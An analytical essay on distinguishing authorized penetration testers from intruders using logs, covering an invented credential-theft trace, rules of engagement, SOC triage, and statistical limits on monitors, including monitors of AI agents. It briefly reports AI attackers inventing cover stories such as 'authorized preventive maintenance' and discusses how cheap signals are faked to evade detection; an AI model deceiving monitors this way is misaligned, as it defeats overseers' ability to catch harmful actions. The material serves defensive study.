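# Telling an authorized penetration tester from an attacker by behavior alone

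## Penetration tests, intrusions and what security monitoring records

A penetration test is an authorized attempt to break into a computer system to find its weaknesses. Penetration testers use many of the same methods as criminals. System administrators and the scripts they write also use some of these methods for maintenance. Permitted and hostile activity can therefore look much alike in the records an organization collects when it monitors its network. Security teams have long had to tell the two apart. Developers of AI systems now face a version of the same problem when someone asks a model to help attack a server or when an AI agent carries out the attack itself.

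A *monitor* is a person, rule or model that reads a recorded sequence of actions, called a *trace*, and decides whether to raise an alarm or intervene. Each line of the short invented trace below gives the time, the computer, the account and the action.

```
 1  02:11  WS-114  ops-07      logs in through the remote-access gateway
 2  02:13  WS-114  ops-07      lists the members of the group Domain Admins
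 3  02:14  WS-114  ops-07      lists the servers in the domain
 4  02:19  WS-114  ops-07      opens a command shell with administrator rights
 5  02:21  WS-114  ops-07      copies the machine's stored credentials to a file
 6  02:26  PAY-02  svc-backup  logs in over the network from WS-114
 7  02:27  PAY-02  svc-backup  lists the shared folders
 8  02:31  PAY-02  svc-backup  reads 412 files in one folder
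 9  02:38  PAY-02  svc-backup  creates a compressed archive of the folder
10  02:40  PAY-02  svc-backup  logs out
```

A domain is a set of computers and accounts that a company manages centrally, usually with Microsoft's Active Directory software. Domain administrators control everything in it. Credentials are passwords and the digital keys that can be used in place of them. WS-114 is a workstation, and PAY-02 is the payroll server.

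A penetration tester could have produced these ten lines. The client has given her the account ops-07 and wants to know how far an ordinary user could get. She looks up who controls the domain, finds the backup account's password among the credentials on the workstation, uses it to log in to the payroll server, and packs a folder into an archive to show that a thief could have taken it. An intruder who bought the password for ops-07 would take the same route for the same technical reasons. He would do something different with the archive, but only after line 10.

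The activity also fits an administrator who is replacing the payroll server. He checks which accounts hold domain-wide rights, exports the saved credentials because the new machine will need them, logs in with the backup account because it can read every folder, and makes a copy before he changes anything. A deployment script that a colleague wrote months ago could also have run the same steps on schedule, with nobody at a keyboard.

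The hour is weak evidence. Intruders often work at night, but maintenance and testing also happen then, when nobody needs the payroll. The *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (2008), from the US standards institute NIST, suggests evening hours for tests on a working site. Line 5 is more useful. If the log named a program built for stealing passwords from memory, the administrator and the script would become much less likely, but the tester and the intruder would both remain possible, since both use such programs.

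### Penetration tests and red-team exercises

NIST says penetration testers "mimic real-world attacks", often with real attacks on real systems and data. It divides a test into planning, discovery, attack and reporting. Discovery and attack form a loop, because testers find further machines to try from each one they enter.

The term "penetration test" covers assignments of different sizes. For *Understanding Hackers' Work*, Happe and Cito (2023) interviewed twelve professionals, mostly about how such jobs run. A vulnerability assessment, which checks many machines for known flaws, takes one person two to four days. A penetration test in the narrow sense examines a single target in depth and takes one or two people five to ten days. A test of a company's internal network takes about as long, and the goal is usually to gain domain administrator rights.

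Red teaming is larger and always covert. A red team is a group of authorized testers who pursue an attacker's goal, such as access to a particular source code repository, and test whether the defenders notice. Happe and Cito found teams of three or four people working for thirty days or more. The teams first study how the company operates and then shape their attacks to resemble its expected traffic and behavior, so a red team's recorded activity may look more like ordinary office work than a clumsy administrator's does. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) runs assessments called SILENTSHIELD, which begin with a long simulation of a foreign state's operations, without notice to the defenders. The team meets with the defenders only after the simulation. Some financial firms must undergo "threat-led" penetration tests, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated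 Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets the criteria for identifying them.

Many internal tests start from an *assumed breach*. The client supposes that an attacker will get into the network sooner or later, and gives the testers a computer inside it, sometimes with a working account, so that they can spend their time on what an attacker would do next. *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (Happe and Cito, 2025) describes a program, driven by a large language model, that carried out such a test on a practice network and took over accounts without human help. An assumed breach involves no break-in, which is where a monitor would most naturally look for trouble. Line 1 of the trace is a login with a valid password, and it would look the same if a criminal had stolen the password.

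### What the contract and the rules of engagement contain

The clearest difference between a tester and an intruder is paperwork. A contract covers the commercial terms, often including liability and confidentiality, and the *rules of engagement* set out what the testers may do. NIST's online glossary entry *Rules of Engagement (ROE)* defines them as guidelines and constraints, set before the test starts, that authorize the team to carry out defined activities without asking again. Testers need these rules because an organization's own policies usually forbid the things a penetration tester does.

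NIST's 2008 guide recommends that the document name the testers and list the systems they may test, by network address. It should also list the systems they must leave alone, and NIST gives a payroll database as an example. The document should set out the permitted kinds of testing, including how the testers will obtain passwords if they plan to crack them, and state prohibited actions unambiguously. It should also give the testing hours, the people to call, and the procedure if a real attacker appears during the test. If another company owns part of the network, that company must usually agree in writing. The leader of the test team and the organization's senior management sign the document.

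As in these documents, *authorization* here means permission, from someone entitled to give it, for a named party to take certain actions on certain systems during a certain period. Its *scope* is those actions, systems and period. A *scope record* is a document or data entry that states the scope and that a monitor can compare with the trace.

Authorization in this sense applies to individual actions, so a tester can be authorized for the action on one line and not for the action on the next. If PAY-02 is on the exclusion list, the tester's actions on the first five lines are authorized and her action on line 6 is a violation, even though she would have done the same thing on a permitted server.

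NIST also asks that the plan give the network addresses from which the testers will work, so that administrators can tell the test from a real attack. This implies that the attack traffic alone is not enough to tell them apart. In covert tests, the staff monitoring the network may not have these addresses. The guide notes that testers who use an independent internet connection are harder for security staff to identify, and counts this as an advantage. The testers do keep a log with time, name, source, target, tool and command, which the organization can later use to separate their actions from an adversary's. It may need the log because someone else can attack during the test, so knowing that a test is under way does not account for all suspicious activity.

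### What the logs hold and what they leave out

Three kinds of log would have contributed to the invented trace. Endpoint logs come from individual computers and record which programs start, under which account, often with the full command, and which files they open. Network logs record the source, destination, time, protocol and amount of data for each connection. Identity logs come from the systems that check passwords and grant rights, and they record logins, failed logins and changes to accounts and groups. A company with only network logs would see a connection from WS-114 to PAY-02 at 02:26, and perhaps how much data it carried, but nothing from lines 4, 5 or 9.

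Even when a sensor covers an activity, the analyst may see only a reduced record of it. Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (2024), studied four years of network alerts at a US supercomputing center. To limit the number of alerts, the center's software summarized a scan of many machines in one alert and dropped the list of machines. The researchers could identify the target from the alert itself in only 52% of the 14.4 million alerts about attempted attacks. They recovered many of the other targets from the connection logs, which the center deletes after two years because of their size.

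Some intrusions produce little network activity. Network alerts missed four of the eleven successful attacks in that period, in which the attacker took a few credentials or meeting notes, or sent a handful of phishing emails. The alerts caught attackers who went on to scan or guess passwords from the captured machine. Logins from abroad didn't help identify attackers, since the center's legitimate users are researchers in many countries.

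Better sensors would fill some of these gaps, but logs record facts about machines and accounts, such as an address, a user name, a count or the action a firewall took. An account name identifies the account, but not who is using it. The agreement that makes line 8 acceptable may be a signed PDF in the legal department or something the head of IT said on the phone.

### How an alert travels through a security operations center

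An organization's *security operations center*, or SOC, is the team that receives and investigates its security alerts. Some companies run their own and others buy the service. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022), in *99% False Positives*, interviewed 21 practitioners from seven SOCs and found that the SOCs handled alerts in much the same way. Detection tools on computers and networks produce alerts. A central system, called a SIEM (security information and event management), collects these together with raw logs and background information, and raises an alarm when the combination matches a rule the team has written. An analyst then uses a *playbook*, which lists the steps for each kind of case, to decide whether the alarm is real. If it might be, the analyst passes it upward or to the client.

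In the invented case, the copying of credentials at line 5 would probably set off an alert, and the SIEM might link it to the login at line 6. The analyst would then look outside the trace to find out who owns ops-07 and whether there is a maintenance ticket for PAY-02 or a notice of a test. Expel runs a SOC as a service, and its customer documentation, *Understanding investigations*, includes a "Verify Action" step in which the client confirms whether the activity was authorized.

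An experiment by Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), reported in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, illustrates why this outside information matters. They gave twelve analysts at a European SOC six real cases from its own files, along with the usual tools, including a database of the company's machines and their roles. In one case, a scheduled scan from an internal computer had probed the network for weaknesses and set off fifteen alerts in four hours. All twelve analysts judged it harmless, and eight gave the correct reason, which they had found in the machine database and the scanner's identifier. The researchers rate this alarm as trivial with that context but as needing further investigation without it. The sample was small and came from one SOC, and no group worked without the database, so the experiment cannot measure how much worse the analysts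 would have done.

In practice, analysts often lack this context. One analyst told Alahmadi and colleagues about a flood of unusual network messages that the networking team could not explain either. The cause was a new security tool that someone had installed without telling anyone. At the supercomputing center, Yang and colleagues investigated the most persistent "attacker" in their data, an outside address that had made attempts on 573 separate days. A member of the SOC had set it up to test the center's automatic blocking and had not documented it.

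### False positives and benign triggers

When an analyst closes a case as harmless, the alert may have been either a false positive or a benign trigger. A *false positive* wrongly reports suspicious activity, as when a faulty rule flags a printer update as credential theft. A *benign trigger* correctly detects what it was written to detect, but the activity has a legitimate explanation, such as a hired tester copying credentials. One analyst interviewed by Alahmadi and colleagues explained that such activity is not malicious and "just manifests in the same way as particular malware would".

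The distinction is not always clear. Another interviewee had a client that sells drop-leaf tables, and every sale set off a database attack alarm, because "drop table" is also a database command that deletes data. The rule matched the words it was written to match, and Alahmadi and colleagues discuss the case among benign conditions that tools flag as malicious. By the definitions above, though, it is a false positive, because the alarm reported an attack command when there was only a furniture order.

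False positives and benign triggers need different remedies. An engineer can fix a false positive by writing a better rule. But a rule changed to ignore a tester copying credentials would also ignore an intruder doing the same, unless it used something besides behavior, such as a list of the testers' addresses. Yang and colleagues could attribute nearly half of their center's recent alerts to benign triggers.

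Sources label alarms differently, which makes published figures hard to compare. Microsoft requires users of its Sentinel monitoring product to choose a label when they close a case. The options include true positive, two kinds of false positive, and "Benign Positive – suspicious but expected". An answer on Microsoft's support site gives a penetration test as an example of the benign kind. Moosmann and colleagues classify the scheduled scan as a false positive. In another of their cases, security software had quarantined a malicious script. The study's correct answer was "true positive", and one of the three best analysts explained the alarm as a penetration test.

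### Behavior, intent and authorization

The phrase "legitimate explanation" combines intent and authorization, which must be kept separate in the rest of the subject. *Behavior* is what the actor does, and the trace is a partial record of it. *Intent* is what the actor is trying to achieve. *Authorization*, as defined above, is permission from someone else. Intent and authorization can vary independently, which gives four combinations.

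| | Authorized | Not authorized |
|---|---|---|
| **No harmful intent** | A hired tester copies payroll files to prove that she could, and reports it | A researcher whom nobody invited finds a way into the payroll server and reports the flaw |
| **Harmful intent** | A payroll employee opens salary files, as his job allows, in order to steal and sell them | A criminal logs in with a stolen password and copies the files |

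The employee is on the left because he has permission to open those files, regardless of his mood. That permission does not extend to selling them, and courts have disagreed over whether a bad purpose can cancel permission to use a computer. The researcher is on the right because he lacks the owner's consent, despite his good intentions. He can move to the left if the company runs a vulnerability disclosure program, a standing invitation to outsiders to look for flaws under published conditions.

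Disclosure programs can leave traces. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* recounts an assessment in which a red team failed to get into a US infrastructure organization by email. The team then found a web shell, a small program that lets someone control a web server remotely, left over from an earlier disclosure program. It entered through the shell and immediately reported it to its contacts inside the organization, called "trusted agents". A criminal could have entered through the same shell but would not have reported it.

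Testers and attackers are hard to tell apart partly because intent has layers. The tester and the criminal both choose their commands to gain control of the domain, but they want that control for different purposes. A script has no intent of its own, so the relevant intent belongs to the person who wrote or started it. That person may have been asleep when it ran at 02:11, or may be an intruder who found the script on the server.

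This leaves two questions. Can a reader who has only the ten lines tell what the actor was trying to achieve? And can they tell whether anyone entitled to give permission had given it?

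## Why the same behavior can be authorized or not, and how much behavior reveals

Nobody can tell from the ten lines alone whether the person had permission, because that depends on whether somebody else granted it, perhaps weeks earlier and elsewhere.

Consent can make an act permissible without changing how it looks. Hurd (2005), in *Was the Frog Prince Sexually Molested?*, a review of a book on consent in criminal law, writes that consent "turns trespasses into dinner parties". The guests come through the same door and sit in the same chairs as trespassers would. Bolinger, in *Moral Risk and Communicating Consent*, gives the example of borrowing a mug, which can wrong the owner if the owner has not agreed. A bystander who sees only a hand picking up the mug cannot tell whether the owner has agreed.

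Watching the person who supposedly consented may not show whether they did, either. Hurd discusses an old American case in which a woman joined a line of immigrants receiving smallpox vaccinations and held out her arm, without understanding that the doctor would inject her. The doctor had every reason to think she agreed, but in Hurd's view she had not consented. A help desk can likewise create an account for a tester whom nobody with the necessary authority has approved.

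### The argument from identical traces

Applied to computer systems, the argument runs as follows.

An action is authorized only if someone entitled to permit it has allowed this party to take it on this system at this time.

Premise 2: Such permission can be present or absent without any difference in the trace.

Premise 3: A rule that reads only the trace gives the same verdict on identical traces.

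Conclusion: There are pairs of cases, one authorized and one not, in which every such rule is wrong about at least one.

Premise 1 restates the definition of authorization. Premise 3 holds for a list of attack signatures, a language model or an experienced analyst, as long as the verdict doesn't depend on looking anything up. A rule that chooses at random can give different verdicts on identical traces, but it will be right only by luck. Premise 2 needs an example.

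Suppose a contract lets a tester attack a company's servers until midnight on Friday. At six that evening she starts a script that tries a password every few minutes. She means to stop it before midnight but falls asleep. The script's attempt at 23:58 is authorized and its attempt at 00:02 is not, even though neither the script's behavior nor her intent to do only the job she was hired for has changed.

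The two attempts have different timestamps, so their traces are not identical, but the timestamps help only a monitor that also has the end time of the permission. If the client had signed a one-week extension on Friday afternoon, the 00:02 attempt would have been authorized, and its trace would have been the same to the second. Only the signature would differ. A monitor that had the original contract but not the extension, perhaps because the extension was still in somebody's inbox, would wrongly treat the attempt as unauthorized.

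The argument holds if some authorized and unauthorized traces match, even if others are unambiguous. Most clients may never permit something as extreme as wiping the payroll server, and a monitor may well be right to judge it an attack. But a company that wants to rehearse recovery from its backups could authorize even that.

Designers of controls for AI agents face the same problem. *Faramesh* (2026), which describes a system for approving agents' actions before they happen, gives the example of a customer refund. A log can record that the refund occurred, but not why it was permitted or which version of the policy applied. According to *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026), whether an action is authorized must depend on its context rather than its content. At every step, a system would have to check who issued the command, whether the overall task is sanctioned,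 whether the action serves that task, and whether information stays within its permitted boundaries.

What a monitor can check therefore depends on the information its builders give it. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) ranks monitors for AI agents by how much they can observe. The lowest monitor sees the agent as a black box. Higher ones also receive information such as the user's intent, consent and delegation of authority. A monitor can detect violations of consent and delegation once it has the corresponding record, which for a penetration test would be a record of the test's authorized scope.

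A limit on *purpose* is harder to check, even with good records. In Pandey and colleagues' example, a user lets a scheduling assistant share when she is free but not why she is busy. The assistant offers Tuesday at ten, when she is free, so the message looks fine. But the assistant may have chosen that free slot based on whether a busy slot holds a confidential interview or an ordinary meeting. Detecting this requires comparing two runs with the same free slots but different reasons for the busy ones. Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor that judges runs one at a time and never raises a false alarm detects none of these violations, whatever model or method it uses, because each run complies when taken alone.

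### Good odds instead of certainty

None of this should trouble a working analyst much, because security teams do not expect proof. A monitor that was right in ninety-nine cases out of a hundred would be extremely valuable, even if it misjudged a tester because of their sleeping habits and an unfiled extension.

The objection is correct. Because hostile and authorized actors can leave identical traces, no rule can tell them apart perfectly, but a good rule might still fail only rarely. How often it fails depends on how much the traces of hostile actors differ from those of testers, administrators and scripts that act with permission.

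Statisticians have a measure for this. Imagine a list of every possible trace, with two probabilities beside each: the probability P_H that a hostile actor would produce it and the probability P_S that a sanctioned actor would. Now pick any group of traces, and subtract the probability that a sanctioned actor produces one of them from the probability that a hostile actor does. The *total variation distance*, or TV, is the largest difference that any choice of group can give. It is 0 if both kinds of actor produce every trace equally often, and 1 if they never produce the same trace. An equivalent formula adds up the differences over all traces x:

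TV = ½ Σ |P_H(x) − P_S(x)|

TV fixes the lowest error that any monitor can achieve when hostile and sanctioned cases are equally common. Carnegie Mellon University's *Lecture Notes 27* give a short proof. Let A be the group of traces on which a monitor raises an alarm. The monitor errs when a sanctioned actor produces a trace in A, and also when a hostile actor produces one outside it. With half the cases on each side, its error rate is

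½ [P_S(A) + 1 − P_H(A)] = ½ [1 − (P_H(A) − P_S(A))]

The best monitor maximizes P_H(A) − P_S(A), and the maximum is TV by definition. The lowest error rate is therefore (1 − TV)/2. A monitor achieves this rate by raising an alarm whenever a hostile actor is more likely than a sanctioned one to have produced the trace.

Suppose 60% of attackers and 40% of authorized testers export stored credentials, and their traces don't otherwise differ. The total variation distance (TV) between the two groups' behavior is then 0.2, and if the groups are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is 40%. Among 100 attackers and 100 authorized testers, a monitor that flags every export would miss 40 attackers and wrongly flag 40 testers. Tossing a coin would produce 100 errors on average instead of 80. Lowering the error rate to 5% would require a TV of 0.9.

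The midnight example is the extreme case. TV is 0 between the versions with and without the extension, so the best monitor does no better than a coin flip.

*Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) derives the same formula for software that tries to distinguish human from machine-written prose, and the derivation would be the same for any other kind of evidence. Its main point is that the overlap is a property of the evidence, so a better algorithm can approach the limit but cannot recover information that the evidence doesn't contain. *Statistical foundations of audit trail analysis for the detection of computer misuse* (Helman and Liepins, 1993) had already applied this idea to computer security. It modeled legitimate use and misuse as two random processes and proved that the difference between them limits the accuracy of any detector. It added that real detectors can fall far below the limit,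 and that choosing carefully which attributes to examine can improve them.

In practice nobody knows the two lists of probabilities, and neither side really has a single list. Schnell makes this point about writing, where a schoolchild in an exam and a novelist on a fifteenth draft are not samples from the same source. Authorized activity is just as mixed, since a five-day test of one server and a covert exercise lasting months leave very different records. A ransomware gang and a resentful employee also leave very different records. A monitor that can tell one testing firm from one gang may fail on the next pair, and its accuracy in a trial is weak evidence of its accuracy on pairs the trial left out.

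### When a longer trace helps

One way to compensate for weak evidence is to collect more of it. In the example above, the monitor could check 25 independent marks instead of one, each present in 60% of hostile traces and 40% of sanctioned ones. If it raises an alarm when at least 13 are present, its error rate falls from 40% to about 15%. With 101 such marks and an alarm at 51, the rate is about 2%.

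Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) use this effect in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* to argue that detection is possible whenever two sources differ at all, because the total variation (TV) distance between collections of samples approaches 1 exponentially fast as the collections grow. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) gives the number of samples needed as on the order of 1/TV², which is 25 for a single-sample TV of 0.2 and 10,000 for 0.01. It also notes that the result assumes the samples are independent and both distributions are known.

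If a tester and an intruder run the same free program to map a network, it leaves the same four hundred lines in the trace. Those lines are equally likely to come from either of them, so they don't help a detector tell the two apart, and four thousand more like them wouldn't help either. Schnell points out that extra evidence can't make the best possible detector worse, but it doesn't necessarily make it better.

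Informative lines can also overlap in what they reveal. An actor who steals a password will usually log in with it somewhere, so the login adds less information once the monitor has recorded the theft. If the monitor counts both at full value, its estimate will be overconfident. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) describes this fault in naive Bayesian classifiers, which treat every attribute as independent. They tend to rank cases in the right order but give probabilities too close to 0 or 1. An analyst can use such scores to decide which alert to open first, but will be misled by reading them as the probability that an intruder is at work.

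Treating log lines as independent can also hide evidence. Two actions may each be equally common among testers and intruders, while a particular order or combination of them is more common in one group. A monitor that looks at lines one by one would miss this difference. More lines help when they add information that the earlier lines did not contain.

### Rare intruders

The error rate of (1 − TV)/2 assumes that half of the cases are hostile. If 5% are hostile, a monitor that never raises an alarm is wrong only 5% of the time, but it is useless because it misses every attacker. An analyst wants to know how likely a particular actor is to be hostile given the trace, and that depends on the *base rate*, the share of all cases that are hostile.

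Bayes' rule combines the two, and it is easiest to use with odds. The *likelihood ratio* of a piece of evidence is how many times more probable it is if the actor is hostile than if the actor is sanctioned. The rule is

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

Suppose that 5% of the episodes that look like attacks are hostile, which makes the odds of hostility 1 to 19. A behavior that is four times as common in hostile episodes as in authorized ones has a likelihood ratio of 4. Observing it raises the odds to 4 to 19, a probability of about 17%, so the actor probably still had permission. A 90% probability of hostility requires odds of 9 to 1, and therefore a likelihood ratio of 9 × 19 = 171. A behavior would have that ratio if, for example, it appeared in 85.5% of hostile episodes and 0.5% of authorized ones.

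Several weaker marks together could provide the same evidence. Four independent marks with a ratio of 4 each have a combined ratio of 256, which raises the probability to 93%. If all four come from a single program that testers also use, they count as one mark, and the probability is only 17%.

The same evidence can also support different conclusions at different companies. A company that has never hired a tester can rule out an authorized test before reading the trace, while one in the middle of a large test should expect many of its attack-like episodes to come from the testers. Elkan gives a formula for converting a probability from one base rate to another, assuming that nothing else has changed. Suppose a vendor trains a product on a collection in which half of the episodes are hostile, and the product reports an 80% probability that an episode is hostile. Because the starting odds were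 even, that corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 4. At a company where 5% of such episodes are hostile, the correct probability is the 17% from before.

Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) made base rates a standard topic in the field. He imagined a small site with a few tens of workstations and about two dozen users that produces 1,000,000 audit records a day. He assumed two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, so 20 of the million records, or 1 in 50,000, belong to an intrusion.

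If the site's detector catches every hostile record and wrongly flags only one harmless record in 100,000, it flags the 20 hostile records and about 10 harmless ones, so 66% of its alarms are true. If it catches only 70% of the hostile records at the same false alarm rate, 14 of its roughly 24 alarms are true, or 58%. But if it catches every hostile record and wrongly flags one harmless record in 1,000, it raises about 1,000 false alarms along with the 20 true ones, so only 2% of its alarms are true. Axelsson concluded that a detector is limited more by its ability to suppress false alarms than by its ability to recognize intrusions.

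He then compared published test results with the target rate of one in 100,000. Several detectors raised between ten and a thousand times too many false alarms, and a few came close to the target. His input figures were assumptions, as he acknowledged, and so was the choice of ten records as the unit, since someone who has taken over a user's account may leave far more. He also had no data on how many false alarms a security officer will tolerate, so he borrowed from research on power stations and paper mills, which suggested that people lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. He added that nobody had shown the target to be unreachable. Erbacher (2022) re-examined the argument in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* and found that it still applies, and that people in the field still lack a clear idea of how low a "low" false alarm rate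 has to be.

Axelsson's calculation concerns ordinary work that a detector mistakes for an attack. Penetration testers create a further problem, which would remain even if that one were solved. An excellent detector could discard nearly all the ordinary work and raise the hostile share from 1 in 50,000 records to 1 in 20 episodes. But it would keep whatever looks like an attack, including competent penetration tests. The analyst would then face odds of 19 to 1 against any given episode being hostile, and the detector would already have used the easy distinctions.

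### Imitation from both sides

The distance between testers and intruders is not a constant of nature, and people on both sides have reasons to make it smaller.

Clients pay red teams to behave like attackers. Regulation (EU) 2022/2554, the European Union's law on the digital resilience of financial firms, defines a threat-led penetration test as a framework that "mimics the tactics, techniques and procedures of real-life threat actors". Under the European Commission's detailed rules for these tests, a threat intelligence provider typically spends about four weeks studying the firm's exposed systems and the groups likely to attack it. The testers build their plan on that research and then get at least twelve weeks to attack the firm's live systems. The defenders don't know about the test, because expecting one would make them more alert than usual and spoil the result. If a monitor could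 easily tell the testers from real attackers by their behavior, that would be evidence that the imitation was poor.

People can behave much like a particular hacking group without trying to copy it. Participants in *StealthCup* (2025), a hacking contest that rewarded avoiding detection, used many of the same techniques as Volt Typhoon, a state-sponsored group that has attacked US critical infrastructure. The comparison covered only techniques that were possible on the contest's network. Two actors can also use the same techniques but differ in timing, order and care, so an overlap in techniques doesn't mean that TV is zero.

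Intruders, conversely, have reason to look like testers or administrators, since doing so may give them more time. *Stinging the Swarm* (2026) describes AI attackers directed at a decoy industrial control system that prompted them to justify their activity. Attackers not instructed to conceal their purpose openly stated aims such as "causing maximum damage". Those told to keep it secret or use a cover story gave explanations such as "authorized preventive maintenance". The excuses depended on the instructions and took no effort to produce, and the attackers invented the organizations they named, such as "ABC Corporation".

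### Marks that are cheap to copy and marks that are not

A sign that someone is an authorized tester can quickly lose its value if intruders can easily copy it. Suppose that 30% of testers' computers have the word "pentest" in their network name and that only 1% of intruders' computers do. Seeing the word is then thirty times as probable if the actor is authorized, and it cuts a 5% probability of hostility to about 0.2%. Closing such cases at once will save an analyst a lot of time until intruders learn about it and rename their computers, which takes a few seconds. Once 30% of intruders' computers have the word in their name, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the name no longer helps tell the two groups apart. An analyst who still closes these cases then does worse than one who never noticed the pattern, because he dismisses the intruders who renamed their computers. Intruders can about as easily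 keep working hours, use a familiar choice of tools, or leave a polite note saying that this is a security test.

Other marks are hard to copy because copying them defeats the attacker's purpose. Someone who breaks in to steal the payroll file can look like a careful tester by leaving it alone, but he then gives up the theft. Telling the company about the flaw he used would also defeat his purpose. These marks can remain useful after they are published, because an intruder who knows that analysts look for them still has to choose between passing as a tester and getting what he came for.

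How much such a mark reveals depends on what the attacker wants. A thief defeats his own purpose by leaving the data alone, but a criminal who plans to sell the access to somebody else loses nothing by it, and may prefer a server where nobody has touched a file. At 02:26 in the invented trace, the actor has only just reached the payroll server, so an analyst can't yet tell whether he will leave the files alone, and waiting to find out may mean watching a theft. Copying data doesn't prove hostility either, since testers do it too.

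Costly marks are also evidence about intent, and only indirectly about permission. An uninvited researcher who means well can show them all.

Some marks are hard to fake for a different reason, which is that the intruder would have to break into something else to produce them. Examples are a connection from an address that the testers registered with the client and a cryptographically signed test notice. These marks help only a monitor that has the list of addresses or can verify the signature, so they belong with the scope record rather than with behavior. Schnell describes signed records of how a text was written as adding to the observation, which changes the odds without breaking the limit that TV imposes. A valid signature does not by itself show that the record is true or complete. For example, a signed notice that the test ends on Friday would not have covered the extension.

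### How sure a monitor has to be before it acts

A 17% probability may sound too low to act on. Whether it is depends on what the two possible mistakes cost.

Let p be the probability that the actor is hostile. Suppose that acting against a sanctioned actor costs 1 unit, that ignoring a hostile one costs 50, and that correct decisions cost nothing. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × 1, and ignoring has an expected cost of p × 50. Acting is cheaper when

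50p > 1 − p, so p > 1/51

which is just under 2%. In general, the threshold is the cost of a false alarm divided by the sum of the two costs. Elkan derives this rule for any decision between two classes and notes that it can be right to act as if the less probable one were true. A bank may reasonably refuse a large credit card payment that is most likely legitimate.

With these costs, an attack-like episode at a base rate of 5% is over the threshold before the analyst reads any of the trace. The analyst can justify ignoring the episode only if the trace brings the probability that the actor is hostile below 2%. The odds must therefore fall from 1:19 to below 1:50, which requires the trace to be at least 2.6 times as probable for a sanctioned actor as for a hostile one.

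"Acting" covers different measures, however, and each has its own threshold. The figure of 1 might describe a phone call to the account's owner. If disconnecting the payroll server by mistake costs 25 and missing the intruder still costs 50, the threshold for disconnecting it is 25/75, or 33%. Elkan warns against cost tables that measure different outcomes from different starting points, and this one needs correcting because staff can't use the server while it is offline, whoever the actor was. A correct shutdown therefore costs 25 as well. Shutting down is then worthwhile only when p × 50 is more than 25, so the threshold is 50%.

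At 17%, the analyst should phone the account's owner rather than disconnect the server. Suppose the owner denies knowing about the activity, and that this happens in 95% of hostile cases and in 10% of sanctioned ones, where somebody forgot to tell the owner about the test. The likelihood ratio is 9.5, so the odds of an attack rise from 4:19 to 2:1 and the probability rises to 67%, which justifies disconnecting the server. A call of a few minutes moved the probability further than the original mark did because it supplied a kind of evidence that the trace lacked. Schnell draws a similar contrast between software that inspects a finished essay and a teacher who can ask the student about it.

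This calculation leaves out some drawbacks of checking. An intruder can go on copying files while the phone rings, and one who can read the company's email may learn that he has been noticed. False alarms also do more harm as they accumulate, because each takes a little attention away from the next. With a threshold of 2%, an analyst acts on cases in which the odds are almost 50 to 1 against an intruder, and Axelsson expected security officers to start ignoring alarms even if a much larger share of them were real. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same dilemma. Responding to every signal is expensive when few users are hackers, but ignoring signals makes the detector useless. The paper proposes "waiting-time policies" as a compromise.

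Automatically comparing an alert with a scope record saves most of the attention a manual check would take, and it can be done for every alert, even when an intruder is unlikely. It fails when the record is out of date, and also in a covert test, because the security team must not have the record. During a covert test, the phone call has to reach someone on the small control team that the European rules allow to know about the test. The account owner and the head of the SOC may both truthfully say that they know of no test.

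## How sanctioned testers and intruders differ in practice

How much a tester's traces differ from an intruder's depends largely on the kind of test the client ordered. The practitioners Happe and Cito interviewed described five kinds.

| Assignment | Covert? | What it tends to leave in the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability assessment | Not usually | Automated probes of many machines for known flaws |
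| Penetration test in the narrow sense | Optional | Days of mostly manual attacks on one target, often a copy that the client provides for the purpose |
| Internal network test | Optional | Password capture, searches of shared folders and moves between machines, all on live systems |
| Test of industrial control systems | Never | Attacks agreed with the client, often during scheduled downtime |
| Red-team exercise | Always | Sparse activity that resembles the company's normal traffic and aims at one objective |

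Some authorized tests are easy to recognize. Clients commonly switch off rate limits and firewalls so that testers can work faster, and for a web application they give them at least one account from each group of users. The tester then tries to open each user's data from the other accounts. An intruder would seldom have such a complete set of accounts, so this pattern is strong evidence of a test.

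Internal network tests are harder to tell from attacks because they imitate ransomware gangs. The interviewees said these tests go from quiet to loud. Testers first listen for passwords on the network and look through folders that anyone can open. With an ordinary account they search further, and with administrator rights on one machine they move to others until they control the domain. Two interviewees said they often obtain a domain administrator's password in the first phase, note it, and keep trying other attacks until their time is up. This differs from an intruder's behavior, because an intruder who already controls the domain has little reason to look for a second way to take it. But the difference appears only after the actor has full control, which is too late for a defender deciding whether to step in.

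Among authorized testers, red teams behave most like real attackers. They set up *persistence*, a way back into a machine after it restarts or its owner changes the password, and *command and control*, a channel for directing the machines they have captured. They also choose tools by how likely each is to be detected. Happe and Cito cite earlier analyses in which criminal groups' activities can be seen as a subset of what red teams do. They did not test this themselves because, for ethical reasons, they interviewed only authorized testers. Even if it is true, criminals and red teams may use the same techniques in different proportions.

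### A comparison of detected incidents

In *When red teams go off the rails, who's at fault?*, Shank and Nahorney (2026) looked for such differences in incidents that the SOC provider Expel handled. They separated red-team incidents from real attacks and sorted the recorded actions by tactic, using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of attackers' methods.

The two groups differed more than one would expect from the interviews. On endpoints, attempts to obtain credentials were 17 percentage points more common among red teams, and efforts to evade defenses were 13 points more common among attackers. In cloud systems the gaps were only about five points, though only red teams moved from one cloud machine to another and only attackers used command and control there.

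The credential figure is relevant to line 5 of the invented trace, where somebody copies a workstation's stored passwords. In *Grading on a curve*, an article from the monitoring company Red Canary, Donohue and Foss count one form of credential theft among the most reliable signs of a malicious actor. Such theft can be a good sign that something other than ordinary work is happening, even though it is more typical of testers than of criminals in Expel's data. Shank and Nahorney suggest that attackers often already have passwords from phishing and need no more. Attackers deployed malware in 63.9% of the cases in which they reached an endpoint.

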